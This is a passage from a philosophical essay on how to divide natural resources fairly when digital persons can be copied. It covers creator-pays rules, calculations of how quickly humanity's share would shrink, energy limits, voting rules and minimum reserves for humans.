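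The author suggests that forcing descendants who are not clones to share their maker's aims would violate the universal rights in the plan's epilogue. That seems right if the maker changes what an existing person wants. It is much less clear if a designer gave a digital person those aims from the start, because that person never had other aims to override. Parents also hope that their children will share their values, and some succeed without violating anyone's rights.

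*AI 2040*'s epilogue would also set aside 10% of resources for people who had behaved altruistically. The critic thinks people would easily learn to game this. The reward would be harder to exploit by copying, since a new copy has not yet done anything altruistic, unless it could claim credit for what its original did. But other new digital people would have no record either, so they would get nothing from it when they started running.

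In a reply to readers of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors said that in practice people should mostly hand such problems to AIs with enough philosophical competence to solve them, but admitted that making such AIs might be very difficult. Even these AIs would have to decide whether the woman's copies should be paid at everyone else's expense. In Waldron's drought nobody chose to dry up the water holes, so it makes sense for everyone who still has water to help. But the woman chose to make eight billion people, and she already had a share she could have divided among them.

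## Who pays for a person someone chose to create

Steiner and Vallentyne would require the woman to provide for her copies out of her own share, because she chose to create them. If the newcomers had appeared through natural forces, everyone already alive would have to give something up.

### Two people and 60 units

Imagine A and B are alone in the world with natural resources worth 60 units, so each has a right to 30. A burns 20 of his units and has 10 left. He can't then claim half of the remaining 40 units, because his right was only to an initial share. B still has a right to 30.

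Suppose instead that A burns nothing but deliberately creates a third person, C, who arrives as an adult. A might propose that all three take 20 units. Steiner and Vallentyne think this is as implausible as A asking for half of the 40 units in the burning case, since A's decision shouldn't reduce what B has a right to. C has the same right as anyone else to an initial share, which was 30 units, so A must give C all 30 of his. If natural forces had made C's arrival inevitable, nobody would be responsible for it, and each of the three would get 20.

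The comparison with burning only settles matters between A and B, though it may sound insulting to C, as if creating a person were a way of wasting resources. C does better when A has to provide C's share, getting 30 units instead of 20.

Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, defends a similar duty with a different argument. He says that without it, someone could use cloning to create millions of people with lives barely worth living, and everyone else would have to transfer resources to them until all were poor. He finds it grossly implausible that anyone should be permitted to do this. A firm could come much closer to doing it with digital people, because copying them takes only hardware, while each human clone would require a pregnancy.

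### When the creator cannot pay

A created person does not lose the right to a share if their creator is dead or too poor to provide it. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that the created person also has a claim against everyone else who already existed at the time. Those others must provide the share if, and only if, nobody can make the creator do so.

Their example has only one newcomer. Suppose instead that A creates two people, C and D. Each has a right to 30 units, so A owes 60 but has only 30. If A gives up everything and B, C and D divide the 60 units equally, each gets 20. B has then lost 10 units after all, through a decision she had no part in. The table extends this to more newcomers, with B and the newcomers always sharing the 60 units equally.

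| People A creates | Units A owes | B's share if A gives up everything | B's share if the newcomers arrive naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 150 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 59 | 1,770 | 1 | 0.98 |

The creator-pays rule fully protects B's share if A creates one person but hardly protects it if A creates 59, because A has only one share to give up. The same problem arises in the valley. If each resident's share was worth $22,000 a year before Monday, a firm that starts a thousand digital persons owes them $22 million a year, ten times the rent on all the valley's natural resources. The firm could not pay this even if it kept everything the copies earned, because each earns only $4,380 a year. The debt would probably be smaller if the fund were worldwide.

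The rule therefore works mainly by discouraging people from creating persons they can't pay for, or by collecting the money in advance, for instance through a bond or permit. Vallentyne's version includes a duty not to create anyone if there is an unacceptable risk that others will bear the cost. Once the thousand are running, their claims fall on the residents whether or not the firm did wrong.

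In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti describes this fallback as an injustice to people who created nobody, one that the rule's defenders accept only to avoid a worse injustice to the child.

One might also object that the rule is hard on poor people. Vallentyne replies that those who became poor through their own choices, after an equal start, have no complaint. Those who started with less than others have a right to compensation, which they can put towards their children's shares. By the same reasoning, if a closed list had left a digital person without a share, others would owe it compensation, which it could use to provide for a copy.

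### Why some egalitarians accept the rule

Steiner and Vallentyne cite earlier proposals that creators pay, by Bruce Ackerman, Eric Rakowski and Nicolaus Tideman, and by Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, who call the rule "Parental Provision". Olsaretti traces the rule to two ideas, that people should bear the costs of their own choices and that a just society must not rank one reasonable way of life above another. If both are right, people who want children are in the same position as people who want a yacht, and neither group can make everyone else pay.

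The rule allows population growth if resources grow with it. Ackerman imagines a million people on a spaceship who reach a world with a million grains of manna. They may have two million children, provided they invest the manna so that there are at least two million grains when the children come of age. Human parents have almost two decades to do this. A digital person can be an adult from the moment it starts, so the firm would need to have the resources ready by then.

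Olsaretti extends the 60-unit example by one generation. If C, who received A's 30 units, later creates a child, C must pass them on. B and the new child then have 30 each, while A and C have nothing. If everyone shared the cost, all four would have 15. Among humans, the people with nothing would eventually die, but digital persons might not. In a long line of them, only the newest member could end up owning any natural resources.

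### Whether everyone should share the cost

The main objection to the rule is that new people also benefit others. *Are Children Public Goods?* (Kimberly 2005) summarises the economist Nancy Folbre's argument that children who grow into productive taxpayers benefit everybody, so people who contribute little to raising them free-ride on parents. Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, sees some merit in this but prefers an argument based on what she calls "socialised goods". Universal pensions, for example, spread the benefits of children across society, so fairness to parents may require spreading the costs too.

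The argument from fair play is weaker for a firm than for parents. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, explains that when some people deliberately bear costs to produce a benefit from which others can't be excluded, those who enjoy it owe a fair share of the costs. Parents cannot charge the strangers whose pensions their children will fund, but a firm can charge for most of what its digital workers do, because it can withhold a translation, for example, from a client who doesn't pay.

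Other people would still get some benefits for free, such as scientific discoveries and tax revenue. But each of the thousand copies in the valley keeps only $2 a day. Even a tax that took all of it would raise just $730,000 a year, less than the $2 million the residents would pay the copies under equal division. New workers can also make others worse off. Olsaretti notes that John Stuart Mill thought having many children in an overpopulated country was an offence against everyone who lived by their labour, because the extra competition reduced wages.

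The argument would be stronger if the digital workers were very productive and the residents taxed them to pay for human pensions. The residents would then have arranged to share the benefits, so it would be hard for them to refuse all of the cost.

Even then, Shields would limit the costs the firm could pass on. He thinks producers may not increase other people's duties just by choosing to produce more. Others owe only a fair share of the necessary cost of producing the cheapest substantial public benefit. If a hundred digital workers would have been enough to produce that benefit, the residents need not help pay for a thousand.

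This limit could also reduce what human parents are owed. Shields suggests that if a country could get the same benefits more cheaply by admitting skilled immigrants, people without children might owe local parents only the lower amount. Digital workers could reduce that amount further because they need no school. Shields cites public spending of $16,390 a year on each American school pupil, or about $213,000 over thirteen years. If digital workers could support everyone's pensions, parents would be owed much less under Folbre's argument.

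Olsaretti makes the more general objection that if parents alone must provide their children's shares, citizens no longer owe one another a fair share, and people without children need not conserve anything for the next generation. She thinks an environmentalist who adopted the rule would have to accept "eco-gluttony" by anyone who stayed childless. This is only partly true of Steiner and Vallentyne's version, in which B may not use more than her own 30 units but may use up all 30, even if she knows that A is about to create C.

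In *Children as negative externalities?* (2017), Olsaretti argues that having children differs from other choices people must pay for. One difference, which she discusses in her later chapter, is that social cooperation depends on each generation raising another. People who claim a full share of what cooperation produces therefore already claim benefits from other people's children. She accepts that the case for making parents pay looks much stronger when people claim only what was there before anyone had children.

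Land, gas and sunlight existed before the digital persons did, so this objection has less force against a Lockean rule than against a rule about income or wealth. But the price of natural resources still depends partly on who wants them. Suppose the valley's resources rent for $2.2 million a year, but would rent for only $1.5 million without the newcomers' demand for electricity. If the hundred residents insist on $22,000 each, they are claiming value that the newcomers' demand created. If the rule guarantees them only what they would have had without the newcomers, they get $15,000 each, which leaves $700,000 a year for the thousand digital persons before the firm pays anything.

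### Who counts as the creator

Vallentyne distinguishes biological parents from what he calls procreative parents, the people responsible for bringing someone into existence. These may include the staff of a fertility clinic, a surrogate mother and the couple who hired them, but not a person cloned against their will. So if a firm scanned a woman's brain without permission and ran a thousand copies, she would owe the copies nothing. Vallentyne thinks the same issues arise for any being with moral standing, including one made in a laboratory.

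In the valley, the firm is clearly a creator, since it planned the thousand and expected to profit from them. Vallentyne's remark about clinic staff suggests its engineers might count too. But it would be strange if an engineer on a salary had to give up her share of nature while the shareholders kept theirs. The firm is not a person and has no equal share to give up, so it has to pay from its other assets. Under limited liability, shareholders can usually lose only what they invested. If the firm went bankrupt after starting the thousand, the residents would have to provide whatever it still owed.

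A state can raise more money than a firm, but much of it comes from its citizens. If a government created a million digital officials, taxpayers who had opposed the plan would help pay for them. The rule would then protect only people in other countries. Olsaretti describes a similar argument by Rawls about two peoples who begin with equal resources and equal populations. One adopts policies that lead to large families and ends up less wealthy than the other. Rawls thought it would be unjust to make the wealthier one compensate the other. By the same reasoning, a government that subsidised firms to create digital persons might share the debt even if it created none itself.

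Who should pay is less clear when a user starts a copy through an online service. The user causes that particular person to exist, but the developer designed the mind and made it possible to start it with a click. Bostrom and Shulman count both as an AI's creators when they discuss who must consider its welfare. This doesn't settle how to divide the debt, which could reasonably depend on what the user and the developer each knew and controlled. A user who thought they were opening an ordinary chat program did not choose to create anyone. Steiner and Vallentyne leave the question of unintended creation open, but the developer knew what the program was and so seems the better party to charge. A user who knowingly orders a digital companion is more like the couple who hire a clinic, and should owe at least part of the companion's share.

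The hardest case is a digital person that copies itself. If we apply the rule literally, the original must hand over all 30 of its units. But both remember deciding to make the copy, and at first they differ in little except the hardware they run on. If closely related copies can share responsibility for what one of them did, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, the two could split the original's share and take 15 units each, while B kept 30.

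This gives the same result as counting one share per lineage, but for a different reason. The two are still separate persons, and they split a share because both are responsible for the decision. A thousand copies that a firm made would not have to split a single share, since none of them chose to be copied. But if the original doubled itself ten times, there would be 1,024 copies with about 0.03 units each, and B would still have 30.

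The copies could object that they did not exist when the original made the decision. Steiner and Vallentyne support them by saying that being deliberately created does not reduce a person's right to an equal share. B therefore keeps her 30 units if remembering the decision makes the copies responsible for it. Otherwise she has to give up some of them, because the original's 30 units are not enough for even two copies.

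### Paying with machines or wages

The firm can pay its debt without owning any land or gas, since Steiner and Vallentyne accept useful artifacts as compensation. It could give each copy a machine, some solar panels or an income from its investments, as long as these were worth a full share. The copy would have to own what it received, because a machine that the firm still owns and can switch off is not a payment.

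Ordinary wages would not count either. If the firm pays a copy $12 for translations worth $12, the exchange is equal and the firm still owes the copy its whole share. Only pay above the market rate reduces the debt. Steiner and Vallentyne make a similar point about someone who buys an ordinary apple from his niece for $100, most of which is a gift. To provide $22,000 a year in this way, the firm would have to pay each copy about $60 a day more than its work was worth.

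The firm might argue instead that it has already given the copies valuable skills. This argument fails if only natural resources count towards an equal share. On Vallentyne's 2002 view, however, a creator owes compensation for using up other people's shares only if the new person starts with poor enough prospects, for example below the average. A firm that created very capable digital persons might then owe nothing.

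But a skill improves a copy's prospects only if the copy can profit from it. Bostrom and Shulman think society might have to limit copies' right to sell the valuable intellectual property they embody, so that developers still have a reason to invest in new minds. If the firm kept the right to sell a skill, it could not also count the skill's full value towards what it owed the copy.

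## How fast humanity's share would shrink

A thousand digital persons would take most of the valley's natural resources but almost nothing from a fund shared by the world's 8.3 billion humans. However, a firm that can start a thousand digital persons can probably start another thousand, and a population that keeps doubling can soon overtake a much larger one.

### The formula for dilution

Suppose everyone alive gets an equal share of natural resources, and people recalculate the shares whenever newcomers arrive. Call the number of humans *H*, the number of digital persons at the start *D*, and the time in which the digital population doubles *T*. After a time *t*, there are *D* × 2^(*t*/*T*) digital persons. The fraction of the resources that goes to all humans together is then:

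humanity's share = *H* / (*H* + *D* × 2^(*t*/*T*))

Humans have exactly half when the two populations are equal, which happens when *D* × 2^(*t*/*T*) = *H*. Solving for *t* gives:

time to parity = *T* × log₂(*H*/*D*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes *D* to reach *H*. If there are 8.3 billion humans and 10 million digital persons at the start, the digital population has to grow 830-fold to match the human one. Nine doublings multiply it by 512 and ten by 1,024, so the two populations are equal after about 9.7 doublings.

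Humanity's share falls to 10% when there are nine digital persons for every human. Growing from one per human to nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, more doublings, for a total of 12.9. The share falls to 1% when there are 99 digital persons for every human, which takes a total of 16.3 doublings.

| Humanity's share | Digital persons | Doublings | Years if *T* is 3 months | Years if *T* is 1 year | Years if *T* is 5 years |
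|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 billion | 9.7 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 48 |
| 10% | 75 billion | 12.9 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 64 |
| 1% | 822 billion | 16.3 | 4.1 | 16.3 | 82 |

After *k* doublings past parity, there are 2^*k* digital persons for every human, and humanity's share is 1/(1 + 2^*k*). It falls from 1/2 at parity to 1/3, then 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. The 1 in the denominator soon makes little difference, and from then on the share roughly halves in each period *T*.

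The decline is much less obvious at first. After five doublings, more than half the number needed to reach parity, humans still have 96%. Their share later falls from 90% to 10% in just 6.3 doublings, or 19 months if the population doubles every three months. People who waited for a noticeable drop would have little time left to choose a rule.

A wrong starting number matters less than a wrong doubling time. If there were only one million digital persons at the start, humanity would reach the share in each row of the table 3.3 doublings later. Even from a single digital person, parity would take only 33 doublings, or just over eight years at three months each. Human births would hardly delay parity, since twice as many humans would add only one more doubling of the digital population.

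In a podcast interview with Wiblin about how an economy run by AIs might develop, Shulman points out that about 10 million humans and close relatives once lived on Earth, compared with 8 billion people today. That growth took many thousands of years. Digital persons would need to grow in number by about the same factor to reach parity with humans, but they might do it within a decade.

### Evidence about doubling times

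There is no digital population to observe, so estimates of *T* have to come from expert judgement, economic models or the growth of computer hardware.

Caviola and Saad's survey is most useful for estimating when humanity's share might start to shrink. The median respondent thought it more likely than not that the first digital mind would be created by 2100. Many respondents expected digital minds' total capacity for welfare to grow rapidly after the first was created, but that could happen without any increase in their number.

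The economist Robin Hanson made the shortest well-known estimate. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy of emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers, and guesses that it might double about every month. If the number of emulations doubled as quickly, a population of 10 million would equal the human population in under ten months and reduce humanity's share to about 1% after sixteen. Hanson's guess depends on emulations being able to do almost any job, including building more computers, so it is little help in predicting growth before they can.

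The only measured trends are in hardware. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

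Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses a measure closer to the work a digital person might do. It estimates the capacity of chips to run AI agents, taking into account the chips' memory and the connections between them. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time from 10 million to parity at this rate |
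|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added each quarter | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 7.3 years |
| Total computing capacity | 3.3× | 7.0 months | 5.6 years |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6× | 5.5 months | 4.4 years |

These doubling times all fall between the three-month and one-year columns of the first table. A five-year doubling time would be very slow by comparison, but it could happen if companies stopped increasing their yearly spending on chips, or if the law limited how many digital persons they could start.

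Electricity could also slow the growth. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), AI data centers had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to peak demand in the state of New York. An 830-fold increase from just ten gigawatts would be 8.3 trillion watts, most of the roughly ten trillion that Shulman gives for all human energy use. Chips are becoming more efficient, but Epoch AI estimates that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, much more slowly than computing capacity.

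Shulman thinks construction could keep up, because a larger population of robots could build more power plants. Laws might prevent this in some countries, but he expects others to permit it once they see how much money they could make, as the United Arab Emirates did when it built up Dubai. He also points out that the world economy once took about a thousand years to double and now takes a couple of decades. That makes a further acceleration less surprising, though we can't infer from it whether the next doubling would take five years or three months.

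### Why computing power is not a count of persons

The starting figure of 10 million has a rough basis in hardware. Shulman treats one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as performing about as much computation as a human brain. On that assumption, adding 10 million H100s is like adding 10 million brains to humanity's 8 billion. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. This doesn't mean that the world then had 16 million digital persons, or enough computing power to run exactly that many.

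In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations, according to its specifications. Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. The comparison with a brain is much less certain, because nobody knows how much computation a digital person would require. Better software could reduce that amount, so the possible population could grow even if nobody built another chip.

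The chips might also run something other than digital persons. A data center that predicts the weather could have as much computing power as a million brains and contain no persons. One chip may run many AI agents at once, while a single large model may need several chips. We can't tell from the number of chips which of these agents or models, if any, are separate persons.

The count is even less definite because it depends on how fast the digital persons run. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's argument that running a mind twice as fast costs about twice as much, up to speeds well beyond the human range. If one H100 can run one digital person at human speed, 16 million H100s could run 16 million persons at that speed, who would have 0.2% of the world's natural resources under equal division. The same chips could instead run 16,000 persons at a thousand times human speed, who would have almost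 nothing. With enough memory, they might also run 16 billion persons at a thousandth of human speed, who would have about two thirds.

Paused copies widen the range further, because they keep their claims without using a processor. If each of the 16 million chips ran a new copy for ten minutes and then stored it, stored copies would outnumber humans in less than four days. Requiring a longer run before a copy counted would slow this down.

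A late start for digital persons might not delay the decline in humanity's share by much, because computing hardware could accumulate in the meantime. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, the 16 million H100-equivalents would become about 1.6 billion by the end of 2030. If engineers then discovered how to run a digital person on one H100-equivalent, the digital population could start at up to 1.6 billion, only 2.4 doublings from matching the human population.

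### What other rules would change

The calculation so far gives everyone an equal share. Under Otsuka's rule, which aims at equal welfare, digital persons would get smaller shares if they could live equally well on less. Suppose a digital person needs a tenth of the resources a human does. Each digital person then counts as a tenth of a claimant in the formula, so 10 million of them reduce humanity's share only as much as one million would under equal division. The digital population must double 3.3 times to grow tenfold, so each stage of the decline comes 3.3 doublings later.

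The delay could be longer. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Each digital person would then need 1/120 as much energy as a human, and the decline in humanity's share would come 6.9 doublings later than if both had equal needs. But if firms made digital persons who needed ten times as much as humans, the decline would come 3.3 doublings earlier than with equal needs, and humanity's share would fall to half after only 6.4 doublings.

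The creator-pays rule has a similar effect for humans who create no one. If creators fully provide for 99% of digital persons and default on the other 1%, only that 1% have claims on everyone else, so the decline comes 6.6 doublings later. The table assumes that nearly all humans create no one.

| Rule | Doublings until humans have 10% | Years if *T* is 3 months | Years if *T* is 1 year | Years if *T* is 5 years |
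|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, recalculated | 12.9 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 64 |
| Equal welfare, digital lives cost a tenth | 16.2 | 4.0 | 16.2 | 81 |
| Creators pay, 1% default | 19.5 | 4.9 | 19.5 | 98 |
| Closed list of humans | Never | Never | Never | Never |

A default rate of 1% looks optimistic once the population is large. After 16.3 doublings, when humans who created no one would have lost half of their original shares, there would be about 830 billion digital persons. Creators would have defaulted on 8.3 billion of them and provided for the other 822 billion. To give each of these 822 billion even a human's reduced share, creators would need to hand over property worth about fifty times all the natural resources being divided, which would be possible only if artifacts had become far more valuable than natural resources. With a default rate of 10%, the rule would delay the decline by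 only 3.3 doublings.

Both delays are short if the digital population doubles quickly. If it doubles every three months, equal welfare delays the decline in humanity's share by ten months and the creator-pays rule delays it by twenty. If it doubles every five years, the delays are 17 and 33 years. Counting each digital person as a fixed fraction of a human can only postpone the decline, because continued doubling eventually outweighs the reduction.

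A closed list of claimants would stop humanity's share from shrinking, as long as people respected the list. If it closed at the start and included the first 10 million digital persons, humans would keep 99.9% of natural resources. Creators who never defaulted on their obligations would also protect everyone else's share, but they could keep doubling the digital population only if their wealth doubled too.

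### A smaller share of a larger total

A falling share doesn't have to make anyone poorer. Suppose that the value of the resources people can use doubles every two years, while the digital population doubles every year. At first there are so few digital persons that each human's holding grows almost as fast as the total. The holding peaks when the two populations are equal in size. Each human's percentage of the total has then halved, but the total has grown 29-fold, so each human has about 14 times as much as at the start. The holding then declines, returning to its original value after a little more than 19 years, when humanity's share is only 0.12%.

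If resources double faster than the population, everyone eventually gets richer. If the population doubles faster, growth in resources only delays the point at which each share starts to shrink.

Shulman is not worried that humans will be unable to support themselves after AI takes over most work, because some governments already spend about half of national output. If output grew a thousandfold, similar spending could make people hundreds of times richer. That is plausible if the recipients are mainly humans, but if digital persons had equal claims to the money and the number of recipients also grew a thousandfold, each would get about what people get now.

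Natural resources are harder to increase than output, though people could reach more of them by, for example, covering more desert with solar panels or going into space. But even ships travelling at the speed of light would not keep up with a population that kept doubling, because the distance they could cover grows in proportion to time, and so the volume of space they could reach grows only with the cube of time.

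Suppose the ships leave when the counting starts and matter is spread evenly through space. Between the first and second doublings of the population, the reachable volume grows eightfold, so each person's share rises. Between the fourth and fifth, the volume grows by a factor of 125/64, or about 1.95, slightly less than the population's growth. Between the tenth and eleventh, it grows by only a third. These ratios are the same whatever the doubling time, but if the population took a thousand years to double, shares could rise for several thousand years before they began to shrink.

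Digital persons need energy to run, so limited resources cap the number who can run at once. Humanity's share stops falling when the population reaches that cap.

### The Earth's energy limit

Shulman estimates that sunlight reaches the top of the Earth's atmosphere at a rate of about 2 × 10^17 watts. Harvesting 5% of this would provide 10^16 watts, about a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses today. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking is physically possible on that much power. If digital minds became equally efficient, 10^16 watts could run 500 trillion of them.

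Starting from 10 million, the digital population would reach this limit after 25.6 doublings. That would take a little over six years if each doubling took three months, or 128 years if each took five years. The table shows each person's equal share if all 10^16 watts were available throughout.

| Doublings | Humans and digital persons together | Humanity's share | Watts for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
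| 9.7 | 16.6 billion | 50% | 602,000 |
| 16.3 | 830 billion | 1% | 12,000 |
| 18.9 | 5 trillion | 0.17% | 2,000 |
| 23.3 | 100 trillion | 0.008% | 100 |
| 25.6 | 500 trillion | 0.0017% | 20 |

Humans today use a few thousand watts each, including heating, transport and industry, so they could keep roughly their present energy use until their share had fallen to a small fraction of 1%. But the last few doublings would be disastrous. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 20 watts would power a human's brain but not the body that keeps it alive. Growing 100 watts' worth of food also takes far more than 100 watts of sunlight.

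The table overstates shares in the early years, because it assumes that people have already built panels for the whole 10^16 watts. If they had only the 10^13 watts that humanity uses today, an equal share would fall to 20 watts after 15.6 doublings instead of 25.6, so a thousandfold increase in energy supply allows ten more doublings. Shulman thinks the rest of the solar system could provide about 2 billion times as much energy as the Earth. Using all of it would allow another 31 doublings, which would take less than eight years if the population doubled every three months.

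More energy would delay the limit but would not raise each person's share once it was reached. If the population grows until there is only just enough energy to run everyone, an equal share is the energy that one digital mind needs, so a larger supply means more minds with 20 watts each. More efficient computers, however, would reduce the share that humans could count on. An AI chip today draws about 1,000 watts at full load. If a digital mind needed one whole chip, an equal share at the limit would be 1,000 watts, which is enough to feed a human. If chips' efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, then after about nine years one mind would need less than the 100 watts that a human body uses.

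Whether the population would grow to the limit depends on who pays for new minds. Shulman and Bostrom explain that firms could keep making digital minds as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Competition would then push wages down towards that cost, which might be too little for a human, or an obsolete digital mind, to survive on. They add that such growth could make demands for transfer payments "effectively insatiable", since any surplus given away could support still more claimants. Growth could stop well before this point if a society limited the number of new minds, or if its digital persons preferred large shares to many copies.

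Rules other than equal division would give humans more at the limit. If a human needs 200 watts to live as well as a digital person does on 20, a rule of equal welfare would give each human about 200 watts, and humans would be so few by comparison that this would hardly affect anyone else. A closed list would give each human about 1.2 million watts, enough to run 60,000 digital minds. Those minds would have to buy or rent their energy from humans.

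The limit of 500 trillion applies only to minds that run at the same time. If paused copies still had claims and there were ten for every running mind, an equal share would be less than 2 watts. Even the running minds would then need more energy than their own shares provided, and would have to buy it from the paused ones.

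## Testing a rule before adopting it

Once digital minds had taken up the Earth's whole energy supply, a rule of equal shares would leave each human with about 20 watts, too little to keep a human body alive. Humans who adopted the rule early might not notice the problem until they no longer had the votes to change the rule, so it is safer to look for failures before adopting a rule.

| Check | Sign of failure | Proposed repairs |
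|---|---|---|
| Does copying pay? | A copy's claim or vote is worth more to its maker than the copy costs | Bonds, quotas, shared votes |
| Can a human live on the payment? | Equal payments fall below what a human needs | A guaranteed minimum, limits on creating persons |
| What protects humans, and on what ground? | The protection depends on humans being powerful, or just on their being human | A reserved fraction, or a minimum based on need |
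| Would anyone enforce it? | The strongest party gains by ignoring it | Property that humans and digital persons hold together, AI enforcers |

### What happens to a basic income

Shulman and Bostrom apply the second check to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that a government might fund from taxes once AI had taken most jobs. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do, and multiply quickly, the government will soon run out of money. An equal payment would then have to fall below what a human needs, towards the cost of running a digital mind.

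Suppose a human needs $11,000 a year. Just 101 digital persons would be enough to take the payment from the valley's fund below that amount. The fund's $2.2 million a year originally gave each of the hundred residents $22,000. With a hundred digital persons added, each claimant would get $11,000, and the next one would reduce the payment to less than a human needs.

The government could instead spend each dollar where it pays for the most years of life, but most of the money would then go to minds that are cheap to run. If the cost of running a copy fell from $3,650 a year to $30, a year of a copy's life would cost no more than a day of a resident's life. Otsuka's rule avoids this result, but the government would still have to divide a limited fund among more and more people.

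Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society would have to favour humans over digital minds with equal or greater needs, restrict how fast digital minds reproduce, or do some of both. In their later paper, they point out that a universal safety net would eventually need limits on reproduction even among humans, but would need them almost immediately with digital minds.

### Votes as a reason to copy

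A rule can also fail by making copying profitable. If the firm paused the thousand copies and collected their payments, it would take in $2 million a year and spend almost nothing on storage. The valley could prevent this by keeping each copy's money in an account that only that copy could use, and only while it was running.

Votes are harder to hold in an account than resources are. Under one person, one vote, the thousand would outvote the residents ten to one and could rewrite any rule about natural resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If a resident made nine copies of herself, she and each copy would have a tenth of a vote. This removes the gain from copying, but a copy that had lived separately for thirty years would still have only a tenth of a vote.

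Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* considers other ways to keep AI votes from outweighing human ones. AIs that do what a particular human wants might get no vote, since they would only duplicate that human's. The law could also cap AIs' combined share of votes, or require new AIs to have randomly varied political views. If the cap were half of all votes and digital persons outnumbered humans 99 to one, each human vote would count as much as 99 digital votes. Random variation seems fairer to individual voters than a cap, and it would stop a rich person from buying an election with copies, because she couldn't predict how they would vote. But it wouldn't solve the same problem for payments, since a copy that disagrees with its maker still has a claim to a share.

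Goldstein and Salib think many such rules would have to go into a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them. For the valley, this means settling them before Monday.

### A baby every few minutes

Shulman and Bostrom test whether limits on digital reproduction are fair by asking whether we would accept the same limits on humans who could reproduce as easily. They imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, one household would have about 105,000 children after a year. If the state paid $10,000 a year for each child, it would then owe that household more than $1 billion a year.

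Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would restrict reproduction under those conditions. Before creating a child, parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits. If we would accept such rules for humans with reactors, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

The comparison also rules out deleting digital persons when a valley has too many, since nobody would accept killing the surplus babies. The limits have to apply before anyone creates a new person. They should also apply to anyone who can create persons that quickly, including a human who orders copies from a firm.

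At a 5% annual return, a bond of $73,000 would cover a copy's running costs of $3,650 a year indefinitely. But this bond wouldn't satisfy a Lockean claim, because an equal share does not depend on need. If creators must provide a full share, as Steiner and Vallentyne hold, the bond would have to be $440,000 to yield $22,000 a year. A copy that keeps $2 a day would need a century to save even $73,000. Bonds would therefore leave reproduction mostly to firms and the rich, and we might not accept that for humans either.

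Permits can spread the opportunity more evenly, but their number has to be low enough. In *AI 2040*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, nations cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power and trading the right to use it. The proceeds fund a citizens' dividend. If a quota let the digital population double every year, 10 million digital persons would still grow to match the human population in under ten years. A quota whose proceeds pay humans well at first could therefore fail the second check later.

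### How much to reserve for humans

People could set aside part of the total for humans instead of limiting the number of digital persons. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise reserves 0.01%. Bostrom and Shulman later list three possible minimums, all of which they think are plausible, in order from the strongest case to the weakest. The first is that everybody should have a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The third is that the humans who are already here should together control a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, spread widely among them.

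The table shows what some of these protections would give 8.3 billion humans if the Earth's 10^16 watts were the only energy available and digital minds were using the rest.

| Protection | Part of the total for humans | Watts for each human |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares only | 0.0017% | 20 |
| 0.01% reserved | 0.01% | 120 |
| Minimum of 2,000 watts each | 0.17% | 2,000 |
| 10% reserved | 10% | 120,000 |

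On Earth alone, the 0.01% compromise would give each human barely more energy than a body uses. If people could use the energy of the whole solar system, which is about 2 billion times as much, the same fraction would give each human 240 billion watts.

A fraction reserved for humans would have to be a minimum. At the start, when there were 10 million digital persons, equal division would give humans 99.9%, and a 10% guarantee would add nothing. That guarantee would raise humans' share only once there were more than 75 billion digital persons, and the 0.01% guarantee only once there were more than about 83 trillion.

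Shulman and Bostrom defend the 0.01% figure as a way to hedge against moral error, give weight to different moral views, and avoid a fight that either side might lose, not as exactly what justice requires. Those are good reasons to make a deal in advance, when nobody knows who will be stronger. They give humans less protection afterwards, because digital persons who already controlled everything would gain little by keeping the deal.

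A minimum based on need is easier to justify. Humans need more energy than efficient digital minds do, and anyone who accepts that everyone should have a decent share has reason to cover the difference. Giving every human 2,000 watts would use as much energy as 830 billion digital minds running at 20 watts each. The Earth could otherwise run 500 trillion such minds, so the digital population would have to stay only 0.17% below that maximum.

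Humans might also appeal to partiality. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and that some philosophers think communities or species may favour their own members. But a principle that favours members of one's community would include digital minds who work in it as advisers, administrators or assistants. The residents might have closer ties to the copies who translate their letters than to humans on another continent. Partiality also seems better suited to deciding what people may do with their shares than how large those shares are. A parent may leave her land to her son, but that doesn't entitle her to take her neighbour's land for him.

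Some contractarians, who derive moral rules from what people could agree to, would give more to whoever has more bargaining power. Humans could use that argument while they controlled the computers, but so could digital persons once they gained control of the computers.

### Whether this is like racial privilege

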